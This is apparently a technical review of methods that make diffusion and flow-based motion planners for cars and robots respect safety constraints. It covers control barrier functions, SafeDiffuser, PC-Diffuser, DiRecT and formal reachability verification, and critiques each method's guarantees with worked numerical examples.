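$\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. (More general versions replace $\kappa b$ with another increasing function of $b$.) Since $b$ falls at the car's speed $v$, the condition becomes $v \le \kappa b$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the car may drive at 8 metres per second now, at 4 when it has 8 metres left, and at 1 when it has 2 metres left. A car that always drives at this limit keeps slowing down, never reaches the line, and never has to brake harder than 4 m/s², which ordinary tyres can manage.

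With $\kappa = 2$, the car could hold 8 m/s until it was 4 m from the line, but would then have to brake at 16 m/s², about twice what its tyres allow. To exclude such cases, the definition of a control barrier function requires that, in every safe state, the system has an available action that satisfies the condition. A system that starts safe and satisfies the condition at every moment stays safe.

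The condition is also useful when the system starts out unsafe. If $b$ is negative, $-\kappa b$ is positive, so $b$ has to rise. A sampler needs this property because it starts from noise, which usually puts some waypoints inside obstacles.

### Moving the waypoints out of the obstacle

While the computer denoises a plan, each column of the table moves from a random starting point to its final value. Xiao and colleagues treat this movement as the motion of a system that they can control. In each round, the sampler proposes a rate of change $d$ for the whole table, and SafeDiffuser replaces it with the rate $\nu$ that solves

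$$\min_{\nu}\ \lVert \nu - d\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(\tau_t)\cdot \nu_t + \kappa\,\bigl(b(\tau_t) - \gamma\bigr) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every column } t$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It changes the proposal as little as the constraint allows. Suppose the waypoint beside the crate must lie at least 1 metre left of the lane centre, so that $b$ is its leftward offset in metres minus 1. The waypoint is currently 0.2 metres left of the centre, and the proposed update would move it right at a rate of 0.1. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the constraint requires it to move left at a rate of at least 0.405, so the solution is to move it left at 0.405. A waypoint 3 metres left of the centre already satisfies the constraint and moves as proposed.

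A violation that shrinks exponentially never quite disappears, so the program sets a small target $\gamma$ slightly inside the safe set, which brings each waypoint across the edge in finite time. In the maze, Xiao and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. With these values, a waypoint with $b = -1$ should in theory need about 4.6 units of denoising time to reach the safe set. Enforcing the condition over the last three of the sampler's 256 rounds was enough in practice.

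This basic version, the robust-safe diffuser, has a side effect that Xiao and colleagues call a local trap. Early in denoising, the waypoints are scattered on both sides of the crate. Later, the network pulls them together into one path, but a waypoint on the wrong side can't cross the crate, so it gets stuck at the edge, far from its neighbour. Every waypoint is safe, but the straight line between two of them may run through the crate.

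Two variants of SafeDiffuser relax the constraint early on so that waypoints can cross:

- The relaxed-safe diffuser lets the program violate the constraint at a cost, then enforces it strictly near the end. In the maze, strict enforcement covered roughly the last ten rounds.
- The time-varying-safe diffuser starts with an obstacle so small that every waypoint is outside it, and expands it to full size during denoising. Its condition has an extra term for the speed at which the edge moves, because a waypoint has to retreat at least that fast when it is at the edge.

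Xiao and colleagues list both variants as free of local traps, but in their measurements the variants only made traps less frequent. The robust version left at least one trapped waypoint in every maze run, while the two variants did so in 36% to 48% of runs.

The next table compares the plain Diffuser with the robust version on the simpler of two constraints for each task. The margin is the lowest value of $b$ in any plan, and its units differ between tasks.

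| Task | Constraint | Worst margin, Diffuser | Worst margin, SafeDiffuser | Score, Diffuser | Score, SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Avoid an added obstacle | −0.983 | 0.010 | 1.598 | 1.519 |
| Two-legged walker | Keep the head below a ceiling | −9.375 | 0.000 | 0.346 | 0.312 |
| One-legged hopper | Keep the head below a ceiling | −2.180 | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Robot arm | Keep within joint limits | −0.057 | 0.072 | 0.650 | 0.925 |

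The worst maze plan ended exactly at the target margin of 0.01, as the theory predicts. Most scores fell slightly, but the arm's score rose, perhaps because the joint limits also prevented collisions. Solving the quadratic program raised the time per round in the maze from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, but a formula that uses only the two most threatening constraints reduced it to 0.007 seconds.

### Denoising time is not driving time

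The scores in that table come from executing the plans, but the margins come from the planned waypoints. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) makes this its main objection to SafeDiffuser, whose guarantee applies over denoising time, although collisions happen over planning time. In the blocked-lane example, the barrier condition controlled a moving car, whereas in SafeDiffuser it controls waypoint values that are fixed before the car sets off.

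The theorem still holds despite the objection. As long as the quadratic program has a solution in every round, every plan satisfies the constraint at its waypoints. This guarantee covers the whole distribution of plans, and guidance offers no comparable guarantee. But the proof doesn't use the car's law of motion, so the car may be unable to follow the plan. Xiao and colleagues also leave safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller.

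In later tests, SafeDiffuser's plans often proved unsafe when executed. In Jang, Ancha and colleagues' *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026), its plans for a simulated hopper satisfied a height limit, but the hopper broke the limit in 85% of runs. When Giaretta and colleagues executed SafeDiffuser's plans, 37% of runs were safe with the robot arm, 4% in the easier maze and none in the harder one. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and Giaretta and colleagues had adapted SafeDiffuser's robust version, which is the most prone to traps. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the gap between plan and execution is too large to dismiss.

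In the septic patient's plan, SafeDiffuser could keep every dose within its limit. But if it enforced a blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg, it would be changing a forecast of the patient's condition. The plan might then include better doses, or it might only predict a healthier patient. The papers that introduce the methods in this section don't test them on medical or financial plans.

### Correcting the speed along the path

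Ku and Lyu's remedy is to simulate the drive inside the denoising loop and apply the barrier condition to the simulated car. In each round, PC-Diffuser works as follows:

1. The network estimates the finished plan from the current noisy table, including the paths of nearby cars.
2. A tracking controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the car's path. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel.
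3. A filter keeps the steering fixed and changes the speed as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition for each car that comes close.
4. The program puts the corrected path back into the table, adds the noise appropriate to that round, and continues.

The filter does not change the steering, because a swerve could take the car into another lane and away from the behaviour the network learned. It measures the gap between cars with a capsule distance. It treats each car as a line segment from the middle of its rear end to the middle of its front end, then takes the shortest distance between the two segments and subtracts half the width of each car. For two cars 1.8 metres wide, side by side with their centres 3.5 metres apart, the gap is 1.7 metres. If the cars were 4.5 metres long and the filter drew a circle around each one instead, the circles would overlap and it would wrongly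 report a collision.

Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives. From a standard set, they selected the 68 scenarios in which the base model, Diffusion Planner, collided. PC-Diffuser cut the collision rate on these from 100% to 10.29%. The rate was 74.29% with guidance and between 78.57% and 88.57% with the three versions of SafeDiffuser.

Selecting only failures exaggerates the improvement, since even a new random sample might avoid some of the collisions. But the competing methods had the same advantage and improved far less, so most of PC-Diffuser's improvement is probably real. A smaller flaw is that the scenario counts don't seem to match. PC-Diffuser's 10.29% is 7 out of 68, whereas the other methods' percentages fit a set of 70 scenarios.

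The selection also leaves out any new collisions that PC-Diffuser causes in the other scenarios. Ku and Lyu give no collision rate for the full set, only an overall driving score, which rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The selected scenarios are about 7% of the set, and their average score rose from 0 to 0.59. That alone would raise the overall score by about 0.04, so the average score on the other 93% can hardly have changed.

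Repeating the correction in every round lowered the collision rate, which was 16.91% when Ku and Lyu applied the filter only at the end. But it also made planning five times slower than with the base model, at about two plans a second. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres between plans.

### Why collisions remain despite a theorem

Ku and Lyu prove that the filter can always find a permitted speed, and conclude that a simulated car that starts safe stays safe. They attribute the remaining collisions to the benchmark, where simulated cars sometimes crowd around the planner's car from all sides. Crowding may well explain some of these collisions, but the theorem wouldn't rule out collisions even with more realistic traffic.

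The gap $b$ depends on the motion of both cars. Let $c$ be the change in the gap for each metre that the planner's car travels, and $w$ the rate at which the other car's motion changes the gap. Then $\dot b = c\,v + w$, and the barrier condition should be

$$c\,v + w \ge -\kappa\, b$$

The condition that Ku and Lyu print omits the obstacle's velocity, $w$. Suppose the planner's car is driving at 4 metres per second straight towards another car, with a gap of 10 metres and $\kappa = 0.5$. Then $c = -1$, and the printed condition allows any speed up to 5 metres per second, so the planner's car satisfies it. But if the other car is approaching at 8 metres per second, $w = -8$ and the full condition requires $v \le -3$, which means the planner's car would have to reverse. SafeDiffuser's time-varying version includes the corresponding term for its expanding obstacle.

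The filter recalculates the gap at each step from the predicted positions of the other cars, so it slows the car as they get closer. However, the condition does not account for how fast they are approaching. Ku and Lyu acknowledge that their method remains reactive and has limited ability to anticipate human drivers.

Adding $w$ would invalidate the feasibility proof. The proof relies on the car being able to choose a speed of zero when no positive speed is allowed, because a stationary car can't reduce the gap. Once the other car's motion counts, the gap can shrink even at a speed of zero, and in some traffic no forward speed satisfies the condition.

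The proof also allows the speed to drop to zero instantly. A car travelling at 8 metres per second needs one second and 4 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The filter calculates acceleration as the change in speed divided by the length of a time step, so with steps of a tenth of a second, an immediate stop would mean braking at 80 m/s². An earlier formula in the paper limits the car to permitted accelerations, but the speed-based version that the filter solves does not. The blocked lane had the same problem with $\kappa = 2$, where a speed could satisfy the barrier condition but require harder braking than the car can manage.

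The optimization program used in the experiments may differ from the one in the theorem. Ku and Lyu report how often slack variables were active in the experiments, but the program printed in the paper has none. Slack variables let a solver violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty, so the theorem does not apply when they are active.

PC-Diffuser therefore addresses the right object, a car moving through time, and performs much better than the methods it was compared with. However, its safety guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary and the car can stop instantly.

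### Constraining only the final plan

Other methods from 2026 change what the sampler has to constrain. Their published tests are simulations with stationary obstacles, except for one set in which a single planner moves all the robots. So the tests don't show how to deal with another driver.

Giaretta and colleagues argue that SafeDiffuser and similar methods constrain too much. A half-denoised table is not a path that anyone will follow, so it doesn't matter if it passes through an obstacle, and forcing it out can spoil the finished plan. Their method, DiRecT, applies the constraints only to clean plans. In each round, it estimates the clean plan $\tilde\tau$ that the noisy table is heading towards and finds a nearby plan $\hat\tau$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

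$$\min_{\hat\tau \in \mathcal{S}}\ \lambda\, C(\hat\tau) + \rho_i\,\lVert \hat\tau - \tilde\tau \rVert^2$$

$C$ is an optional cost, such as fuel use, $\lambda$ sets its importance, and $\rho_i$ sets how strongly the program penalizes departures from the estimate in round $i$. The program then shifts the noisy table by the scaled difference between $\hat\tau$ and $\tilde\tau$. The table can violate the constraints until the last round, when the program returns $\hat\tau$ as the plan.

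DiRecT guarantees that a plan satisfies the constraints if the last optimisation problem has a solution and the solver finds it, which is almost true by definition. A program that sampled without constraints and repaired only the finished plan could offer the same guarantee. DiRecT's earlier corrections matter because they leave less to repair at the end. In Giaretta and colleagues' tests with groups of up to 20 simulated robots, DiRecT produced safe plans more often than the repair-only approach. This agrees with Ku and Lyu's finding that a single correction at the end leaves more collisions.

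Giaretta and colleagues also fitted an approximate law of motion to the training data and included it among the constraints to make plans easier to follow. In execution, 97% of DiRecT's runs were safe in the easier maze, 94% in the harder one and 100% with the robot arm. The best rival in the harder maze kept 78% of its runs safe, but its average score was a tenth of DiRecT's. DiRecT was slow in the mazes, taking about 18 seconds per plan in the easier one and 98 in the harder one. With the arm, it took 0.7 seconds.

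### Constraining only the next step

Jang and colleagues avoid the mismatch between denoising time and planning time by making them the same. Their planner, SafeStreamingFlow, uses a network to predict the next state from the current state, the start and the goal, rather than refining a whole table. A simple controller computes the action that would take the robot to that state, and a filter changes the action only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier condition. The robot takes the filtered action, and the process repeats.

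Because the action is an acceleration, it affects the robot's position only after two time steps. The filter therefore uses a high-order barrier condition, which links the margins at three successive steps. With the same rate $\eta$ at both levels, it is

$$b_{t+2} \ge 2(1-\eta)\,b_{t+1} - (1-\eta)^2\,b_t$$

In the blocked-lane example, the car has 16 metres left and is moving at 8 metres per second, with steps of a tenth of a second. Whatever it does now, it will have 15.2 metres left at the next step. With $\eta = 0.05$, the condition requires at least 14.44 metres at the step after that. The car can therefore cover only 0.76 metres in the second step, so it has to slow to 7.6 metres per second, which means braking at 4 m/s², as in the original example. Unlike PC-Diffuser's filter, this one sets the car's acceleration and can include a limit on braking.

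With such a limit, however, the filter may run out of permitted actions, because an action that is safe now can leave no safe action later, as with the humanoid's footsteps. Jang and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the filter finds a solution at every step, but they do not prove that it always will. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes found no solution, and a few runs broke the constraint.

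On the hopper task where SafeDiffuser broke the height limit in 85% of runs, SafeStreamingFlow never did. It took 7.3 milliseconds per action, compared with about a second for SafeDiffuser, and scored 51.4, compared with 57.4 without the filter. It did less well in a racing simulator when it generated the whole drive in advance. On one track, 20% of runs still had a violation, down from 97%, even though every plan satisfied the constraint. Feedback during the drive appears to be important to the method's safety.

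### Choosing another route

All these methods can fail when a new obstacle blocks the planner's chosen route. Suppose the sampler plans to pass the crate on the left, and a second crate now blocks that side. A filter that makes the smallest possible change will push the path away from the second crate but may never move it to the right, where there is a way round, in which case the car stays safe but doesn't get past.

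*Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) changes the general route before repairing individual waypoints. The planner is trained with a latent code, a list of up to four numbers that determines the general shape of the trajectory. Similar codes give similar paths, so a small change in the code might widen a turn, while a large one might switch the route from left to right. The method first decodes the code into a path and calculates a smooth approximation of the path's worst safety margin. It then adjusts the code under a barrier condition that makes this margin rise. Once the path is safer, a conventional filter repairs any waypoints that still violate the constraint.

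They tested the two stages separately and together. For each task, the table shows what percentage of paths were safe and what percentage reached the goal under one of three new constraints.

| Method | Moving a point: safe / reached goal | Robot arm: safe / reached goal | Maze: safe / reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair only | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Code adjustment only | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 20% / 95% |
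| Both | 100% / 82% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 93% |

An assessor needs both safety and task-completion figures for path repair, because in the robot-arm test it never produced an unsafe path but also never completed the task. Sampling more plans was no substitute for adjusting the code. When Zhang and colleagues drew 64 codes at random, picked the one with the largest safety margin and repaired its path, the arm reached its goal in 36% of runs, and no run of the other two tasks succeeded. The plans with the most clearance tended to stay away from the goal.

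Adjusting the code took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds before the robot moved, which would be too slow to avoid a crate falling off a lorry. The adjustment also depends on the recordings, because the code represents routes that people demonstrated and blends of those routes. The repair stage provides the safety guarantee, which covers only the planned path. For the robot arm, that is the gripper's path, so the elbow could still hit something.

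## Mathematical proof for planners with neural networks

The methods above force each plan to satisfy a constraint as it is generated. Another approach is to prove, before deployment, that no plan the planner can produce will violate the specification. Engineers have long used such proofs for ordinary software. In model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, a tool explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a program and either confirms that all of them meet the specification or returns one that doesn't. A neural network's inputs are continuous, so a verifier can't check them one by one and has to analyze whole ranges at once.

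### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose a tiny network decides how fast the car should move sideways to get round the crate. Its input $x$ is the position of the crate's left edge, between 1 metre right of the lane centre ($x=-1$) and 1 metre left of it ($x=1$). The output $y$ is the car's leftward speed in metres per second. There are two neurons, and each outputs zero when its input is negative:

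$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The specification is $y \ge -0.5$, so the car must never move right, towards the crate, at more than half a metre per second.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $2x+1$ is between −1 and 3, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 3, and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on $y$ is then $0-1=-1$ and the upper bound is $3-0=3$. The lower bound is below −0.5, so the proof fails.

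But the network can never output −1. That would require $h_1=0$, which happens only when $x$ is at most −0.5, and $h_2=1$, which happens only when $x=1$. The interval method treats the two neurons as independent, even though they share an input.

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines in $x$. Over this range, $h_1 \ge (2x+1)/4$ and $h_2 \le (x+1)/2$. Subtracting gives

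$$y \ \ge\ \frac{2x+1}{4} - \frac{x+1}{2} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound is tight enough to prove the specification. The verifier has to choose its lines well, because the line $h_1 \ge 0$ is just as valid but brings the bound back to −1.

Splitting the input range also works. Plain intervals give $y$ between 0 and 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 0, and between 0 and 3 when $x$ is between 0 and 1.

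| Method | Bounds on $y$ | Proves $y \ge -0.5$? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | −1 to 3 | No |
| Straight lines (CROWN) | −0.25 to 2 | Yes |
| Input split in two, then intervals | 0 to 3 | Yes |
| Exact range | 0 to 2 | Yes |

Larger networks make all of this harder. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous one. For example, a neuron in the next layer that computed $\max(0,-y)$ would always output zero, but plain interval bounds would allow outputs up to 1, and the bounds for every later layer would have to include a signal that never occurs. In a wide layer, the errors of many neurons add up. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because each neuron can be on or off, and 40 neurons have about a trillion combinations. Splitting has a similar limit, since halving the range of each of 30 inputs gives about a billion pieces to check.

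### Reachable sets

A car acts repeatedly, so the bounds have to hold over many steps. The reachable set contains every state that a system can reach from given starting states under given disturbances. Suppose $x_k$ is now the car's distance from its planned path at step $k$. At each step, a controller removes half of that distance, while wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by up to 0.1 metres:

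$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the path stays within 0.2 metres of it, because $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$. It can't hit a crate a metre away from the path.

Computing the exact reachable set is usually impractical when the system includes a neural network, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger set misses the crate, the car does too, but if the set touches the crate, the result is inconclusive.

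The method determines how much larger the set is. If a verifier bounds the correction $0.5\,x_k$ separately from $x_k$, it has to allow for corrections in the wrong direction. Its limit on the car's distance from the path then grows from 0.2 metres to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.15. After three steps the set touches the crate, although the car never leaves its 0.2-metre corridor. Simplifying $x_k - 0.5\,x_k$ to $0.5\,x_k$ first avoids the problem. For networks, straight-line bounds preserve how the correction depends on $x_k$, but only approximately, so some error remains and can grow with each step.

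Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, found that larger networks imitated expert behaviour more accurately and had smaller real reachable sets, but that verification tools computed larger reachable sets for them. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed bounded. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit of these tools at a few hundred neurons, whereas generative planners often have millions of parameters.

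Faster computers won't close that gap, so researchers have changed what they try to prove. One group made the generator small enough to verify, while Nath and colleagues left their generator unverified and proved a property of the controller that follows its plans.

### Verifying the generator itself

Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, look for starting noise that always leads to an acceptable plan. For this they need the plan to depend on the starting noise alone, but an ordinary diffusion sampler adds fresh noise in every round. One round has the form

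$$\tau^{i-1} = A_i\,\tau^i + D_i\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i) + R_i\,\epsilon$$

where $A_i$, $D_i$ and $R_i$ are fixed numbers and $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise. Giacomarra and colleagues use a known variant of diffusion that sets every $R_i$ to zero. The sampler then becomes an ordinary function $G$, which turns the starting noise $z$ into a plan $G(z)$.

Their method, certified guidance, then works as follows:

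1. Write the specification $\varphi$ in signal temporal logic and add it to the network as extra layers, so that the final output is 1 if the plan satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Draw some random noise and follow the gradient of the robustness score to a point $z^*$ whose plan satisfies $\varphi$ comfortably.
3. Put a small box around $z^*$, reaching 0.01 in each direction, and use CROWN to check whether every point in the box gives an output of 1.
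4. If it does, extend the box by 0.005 in each direction and check again, until the check fails or the box meets another one.
5. Repeat from new random noise to get more boxes, up to 20 in the experiments with one type of generator and five with diffusion.

From then on, the sampler draws its starting noise only from the union of the boxes, $B$. The new density is

$$p_\varphi(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(B)} \ \text{ for } z \in B, \qquad p_\varphi(z) = 0 \ \text{ elsewhere}$$

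Every plan now satisfies $\varphi$. The relative likelihoods of noise values within the boxes stay the same, and the network's weights don't change.

Giacomarra and colleagues tested the method on a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generative model that turns noise into a trajectory in a single pass. They trained both on paths from a conventional planner. The table shows the percentage of plans that satisfied the formula.

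| Task | GAN, unmodified | GAN, guided | Diffusion, unmodified | Diffusion, guided | Certified (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| Left turn at a crossroads | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacles and a destination | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% | 100% |
| Drone over a city | 47% | 99% | – | – | 100% (GAN only) |

The low figures for the unmodified models have different causes in different tasks. At the crossroads, the training paths could turn left, turn right or go straight on, but the formula accepted only left turns, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would often fail. In the maze and the obstacle task, none of the training paths hit anything, so the collisions were the models' errors. The GAN and diffusion columns are not directly comparable, because Giacomarra and colleagues had to use easier formulas with diffusion to get the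 guidance to work.

A much simpler way to reach 100% is to draw plans from the unmodified model and discard the ones that fail. Giacomarra and colleagues' timings suggest that this takes little time. Getting 200 acceptable plans took about 3 seconds with the unmodified GAN, half a second with the certified one and 20 minutes with guidance. For diffusion, the times were 15 seconds, 2 seconds and an hour. With certification, however, the first draw always works. In the maze, where only 8% of the unmodified GAN's plans pass, 50 draws in a row would all fail about 1.5% of the time, which would leave a car with a fixed deadline without a plan.

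Removing that risk takes a lot of computation, especially with diffusion. One verification pass took about 2 minutes for the GAN and about 120 minutes for the diffusion model, and each enlargement of a box needs another pass. Verifying the diffusion model was possible only because it had six denoising steps, compared with 256 in SafeDiffuser's maze planner. Plain interval bounds were too loose to use. Giacomarra and colleagues could not run the three-dimensional drone task with diffusion because it would have needed more noise inputs and denoising steps.

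The boxes also cover very little of the noise. In the obstacle task, a plan has about 15 two-dimensional waypoints, so the diffusion model needs about 30 noise values. Twenty enlargements would take about 40 hours and produce a box that extends 0.11 in each direction. Even if centred on the most likely noise, such a box would contain fewer than one in $10^{31}$ of the original draws. Many different draws may lead to much the same plan, so the plans lose less variety than the noise does. But with at most five boxes, the loss is probably still large, and Giacomarra and colleagues report that their search kept returning to the same regions.

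They also say that certified plans are at least as likely as guided ones under the original noise distribution. Their figures support this for the GAN in all four tasks, but for diffusion, the certified plans were less likely in all three tasks.

The largest restriction is that each certificate holds for only one starting situation. If the car begins half a metre further left, $G$ is a different function and the proof for the old boxes does not apply to it. A car meets a new situation at every replanning step, so it would need either a new certificate each time or a proof that covers a range of situations, which Giacomarra and colleagues leave to future work. Like SafeDiffuser's theorem, their proof is about plans and does not establish that a car can follow them.

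### Verifying the controller that follows the plan

Nath and colleagues' method, SaGe-MP, treats the generative planner as a source of suggestions and makes no assumptions about how it works. A separate neural network, the tracking controller, compares the current state with the next few points of the plan and computes the control input. This network can be tiny because it only has to correct small errors, not find a route. It had at most 100 neurons, and in most experiments it had two layers of eight.

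To certify a plan, the program fixes it and chains together all the steps of following it, typically 100. Each step contains the controller and the law of motion:

$$x_{k+1} = f\bigl(x_k,\ \pi(x_k, \tau),\ w_k\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the law of motion, $\pi$ is the controller, $\tau$ is the fixed plan and $w_k$ is the disturbance. CROWN then takes a box of starting states and a box of possible disturbances, and returns a box $\hat R_k$ for each step that contains every state the system could be in. The plan passes if

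$$\hat R_k \subseteq \mathcal{S} \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \hat R_K \subseteq \mathcal{G}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe states, $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal and $K$ is the last step. Bounding the whole chain at once avoids much of the growth that would come from putting a fresh box around the states after every step. The program also divides the starting box into smaller ones where necessary.

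The proof covers executed trajectories, at least in the model, so it answers the main objection to SafeDiffuser. It also covers plans that the vehicle can't follow exactly. The controller follows them as closely as it can, and the boxes show where the vehicle goes as a result.

Nath and colleagues sampled 126 plans from a diffusion planner for a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. When they executed the plans open loop, without correcting errors along the way, 78.5% were safe, compared with 94.4% with the tracking controller. Of 108 plans from a flow-matching planner, 68.5% were safe open loop and 81.5% with the controller. For both planners, certification added to tracking by proving plans safe from every state in the starting box.

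Nath and colleagues correctly describe this as 100% safety, but they reach that figure by discarding every plan that fails the proof, so it isn't a success rate like the other two. They don't report how many plans they discarded for these planners, or how many of those were safe and failed only because the bounds were loose. The selection mattered most with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model that planned from a picture and a written prompt. Only 16% of its 50 plans were safe when the controller tracked them without certification.

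In another test, Nath and colleagues compared reachability with simulation. They ran a million random simulations of the quadcopter following one plan past an obstacle and found seven collisions, which showed that the danger was real. A test with ten thousand runs would most likely have found none. The computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the proof immediately failed, as it should. However, the boxes over-approximate where the quadcopter can go, so they can overlap an obstacle that it never reaches. The overlap alone therefore does not certify that a collision is possible, although Nath and colleagues say it does.

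In another test, a safety filter based on a learned barrier function kept a simple wheeled robot safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. A barrier function guarantees safety only if its condition holds at every relevant state, and training had enforced the condition only at sampled states. The result is not evidence against barrier functions that have been proved correct.

Certification is too slow to run while a vehicle is choosing its next action, so it has to be done in advance. It took about two minutes per plan for the planar quadcopter, and about 36 minutes to certify five seconds of flight for a three-dimensional quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state.

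### A library of certified plans

Nath and colleagues build a library of certified plans, because a vehicle with only one would be safe but would lose the variety that makes a generative planner useful. They sample plans from the generator, try to certify each one, and keep those that pass. During operation, the generator proposes a plan, and the vehicle follows the library plan closest to it, measured by the sum of squared distances between corresponding points. For example, if the generator proposes passing the crate on the left, the vehicle does so if the library has a similar plan, but passes on the right if all the certified plans do.

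How large does the library have to be? Suppose each draw from the generator has a probability $p$ of landing close enough to the proposed plan that the two executed paths differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that $n$ independent draws all miss is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{difference} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - e^{-pn}, \qquad \text{so } n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p} \ \text{ draws suffice for a failure rate of } \alpha$$

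With $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, 93 draws are enough. Unless several run in parallel, certifying them takes about three hours at two minutes each, or more than two days at 36 minutes each. For an unusual plan with $p = 0.001$, the number of draws rises to 4,606. A tighter $\varepsilon$ also makes $p$ smaller, often much smaller, because a plan consists of many numbers that all have to be close.

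The sample bound describes how closely the vehicle imitates the generator. Safety doesn't depend on it, since even a library with one plan is safe. The safety proof allows disturbances, but the sample bound requires deterministic dynamics and assumes that plans near the proposed one can also pass certification. In a test with two groups of routes, above and below an obstacle, a library of two plans imitated the generator well, but a city street would need far more plans.

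The library's boxes depend on the plan, the vehicle and the disturbances, but not on the obstacles, so when a crate appears somewhere new, the program only has to check which boxes overlap it. This took 0.12 seconds in an experiment with a grid of starting positions. If the crate blocks every stored plan, the car needs another way to stop safely.

The certificate also holds only if the car follows one plan to the end. A generative planner normally replans several times a second, and switching between two certified plans is safe only if the current state lies in the new plan's certified starting box. Otherwise the car could alternate between left and right until it hits the crate, even though every plan in the library has a proof.

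### What the proofs take for granted

Both methods depend on a correct specification and a correct map. Suppose the car's certified corridor passes 0.2 metres from the crate, but the camera has placed the crate 0.3 metres too far to the right. The car can then hit the crate without leaving its corridor, and the proof is still valid because it assumes the map is correct.

SaGe-MP needs more here than certified guidance, because it also makes claims about motion and so needs the law of motion $f$. The corridor in the earlier example extended 0.2 metres on each side of the path because the controller removed half of the error at every step. On ice, the same steering might remove only a fifth. The corridor would then extend $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ metres on each side, and the vehicle could hit a crate 0.3 metres from the path. Nath and colleagues describe their guarantee as robust to distribution shift.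 This is true for new kinds of plan, because the program checks each plan separately. The controller could also follow Gemini's plans, although it had trained only on plans from another type of planner. But a change in the vehicle or the road changes $f$, and the old proof then no longer applies.

The proof also needs a limit on the size of the disturbances. If gusts push the car by up to 0.25 metres per step instead of 0.1, the corridor in the original example widens from 0.2 to 0.5 metres. Nath and colleagues assume that the limit is known, and note that one can also estimate it from data. An estimate brings back the possibility of error that the proof was supposed to remove. In their experiments, the disturbances reached 0.25 for the planar quadcopter with exact equations of motion. For the same quadcopter with a learned model of its motion, they reached only 0.01, and the starting box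 was a third as wide.

The proof's assumptions about the state estimate are perhaps the easiest to overlook. The proof lets the starting position vary, but in every case that Nath and colleagues list, it assumes the starting speed and orientation are known exactly. The three-dimensional quadcopter, for example, may start up to 0.1 metres from the expected point in each direction, but with no error in its velocity or tilt. The proof also assumes that the controller reads the true state at every step, but real sensors don't measure it exactly. An engineer could add a bounded measurement error to the calculation, but this would make the boxes larger and cause more proofs to fail.

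Nath and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot with two driven wheels, using plans from Gemini. In one of the two examples, the robot had to drive over a burger while avoiding other food. The robot stayed inside the computed boxes in both examples. This suggests that the assumptions were reasonable for a small robot on an indoor floor, but two runs provide little evidence about rare disturbances. The boxes would also have to be much wider for a car in traffic.

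### Faster reachability

By 2026, reachability calculations had become much faster. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, describe DiffReach, a tool that runs many of them at once on a graphics processor. It represents the possible states by a simple formula plus an error interval, so it keeps track of how the variables depend on one another. For motion in continuous time, the bounds also hold between steps, so they can be used to check the safety of the whole path and not only its waypoints.

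In a benchmark that used a neural network with random weights as the model of motion, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN, with slightly looser bounds. It also handled six simulated quadcopters with a combined state of 72 numbers, taking 0.2 seconds to compute 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. In the position dimensions, the sets it computed were on average 1.37 times as large as those found by sampling 100,000 cases. Sampling can only underestimate the sets, so the true ratio is probably lower.

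Shen and Chou also made the networks easier to verify by penalizing large reachable sets during training, which gave much tighter bounds with only a small loss of accuracy. This may matter more than the speed, since a verifier normally has to work with whatever network it is given.

With these changes, a planner could use reachable sets while it was running. In a hardware demonstration without success rates, a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block replanned about 10 times a second. Its planner was a conventional one that searches over actions with a learned model, so DiffReach has not solved verification for large generative planners. The planner also penalizes plans with unsafe reachable sets but does not rule them out, so the chosen plan still needs a final check.

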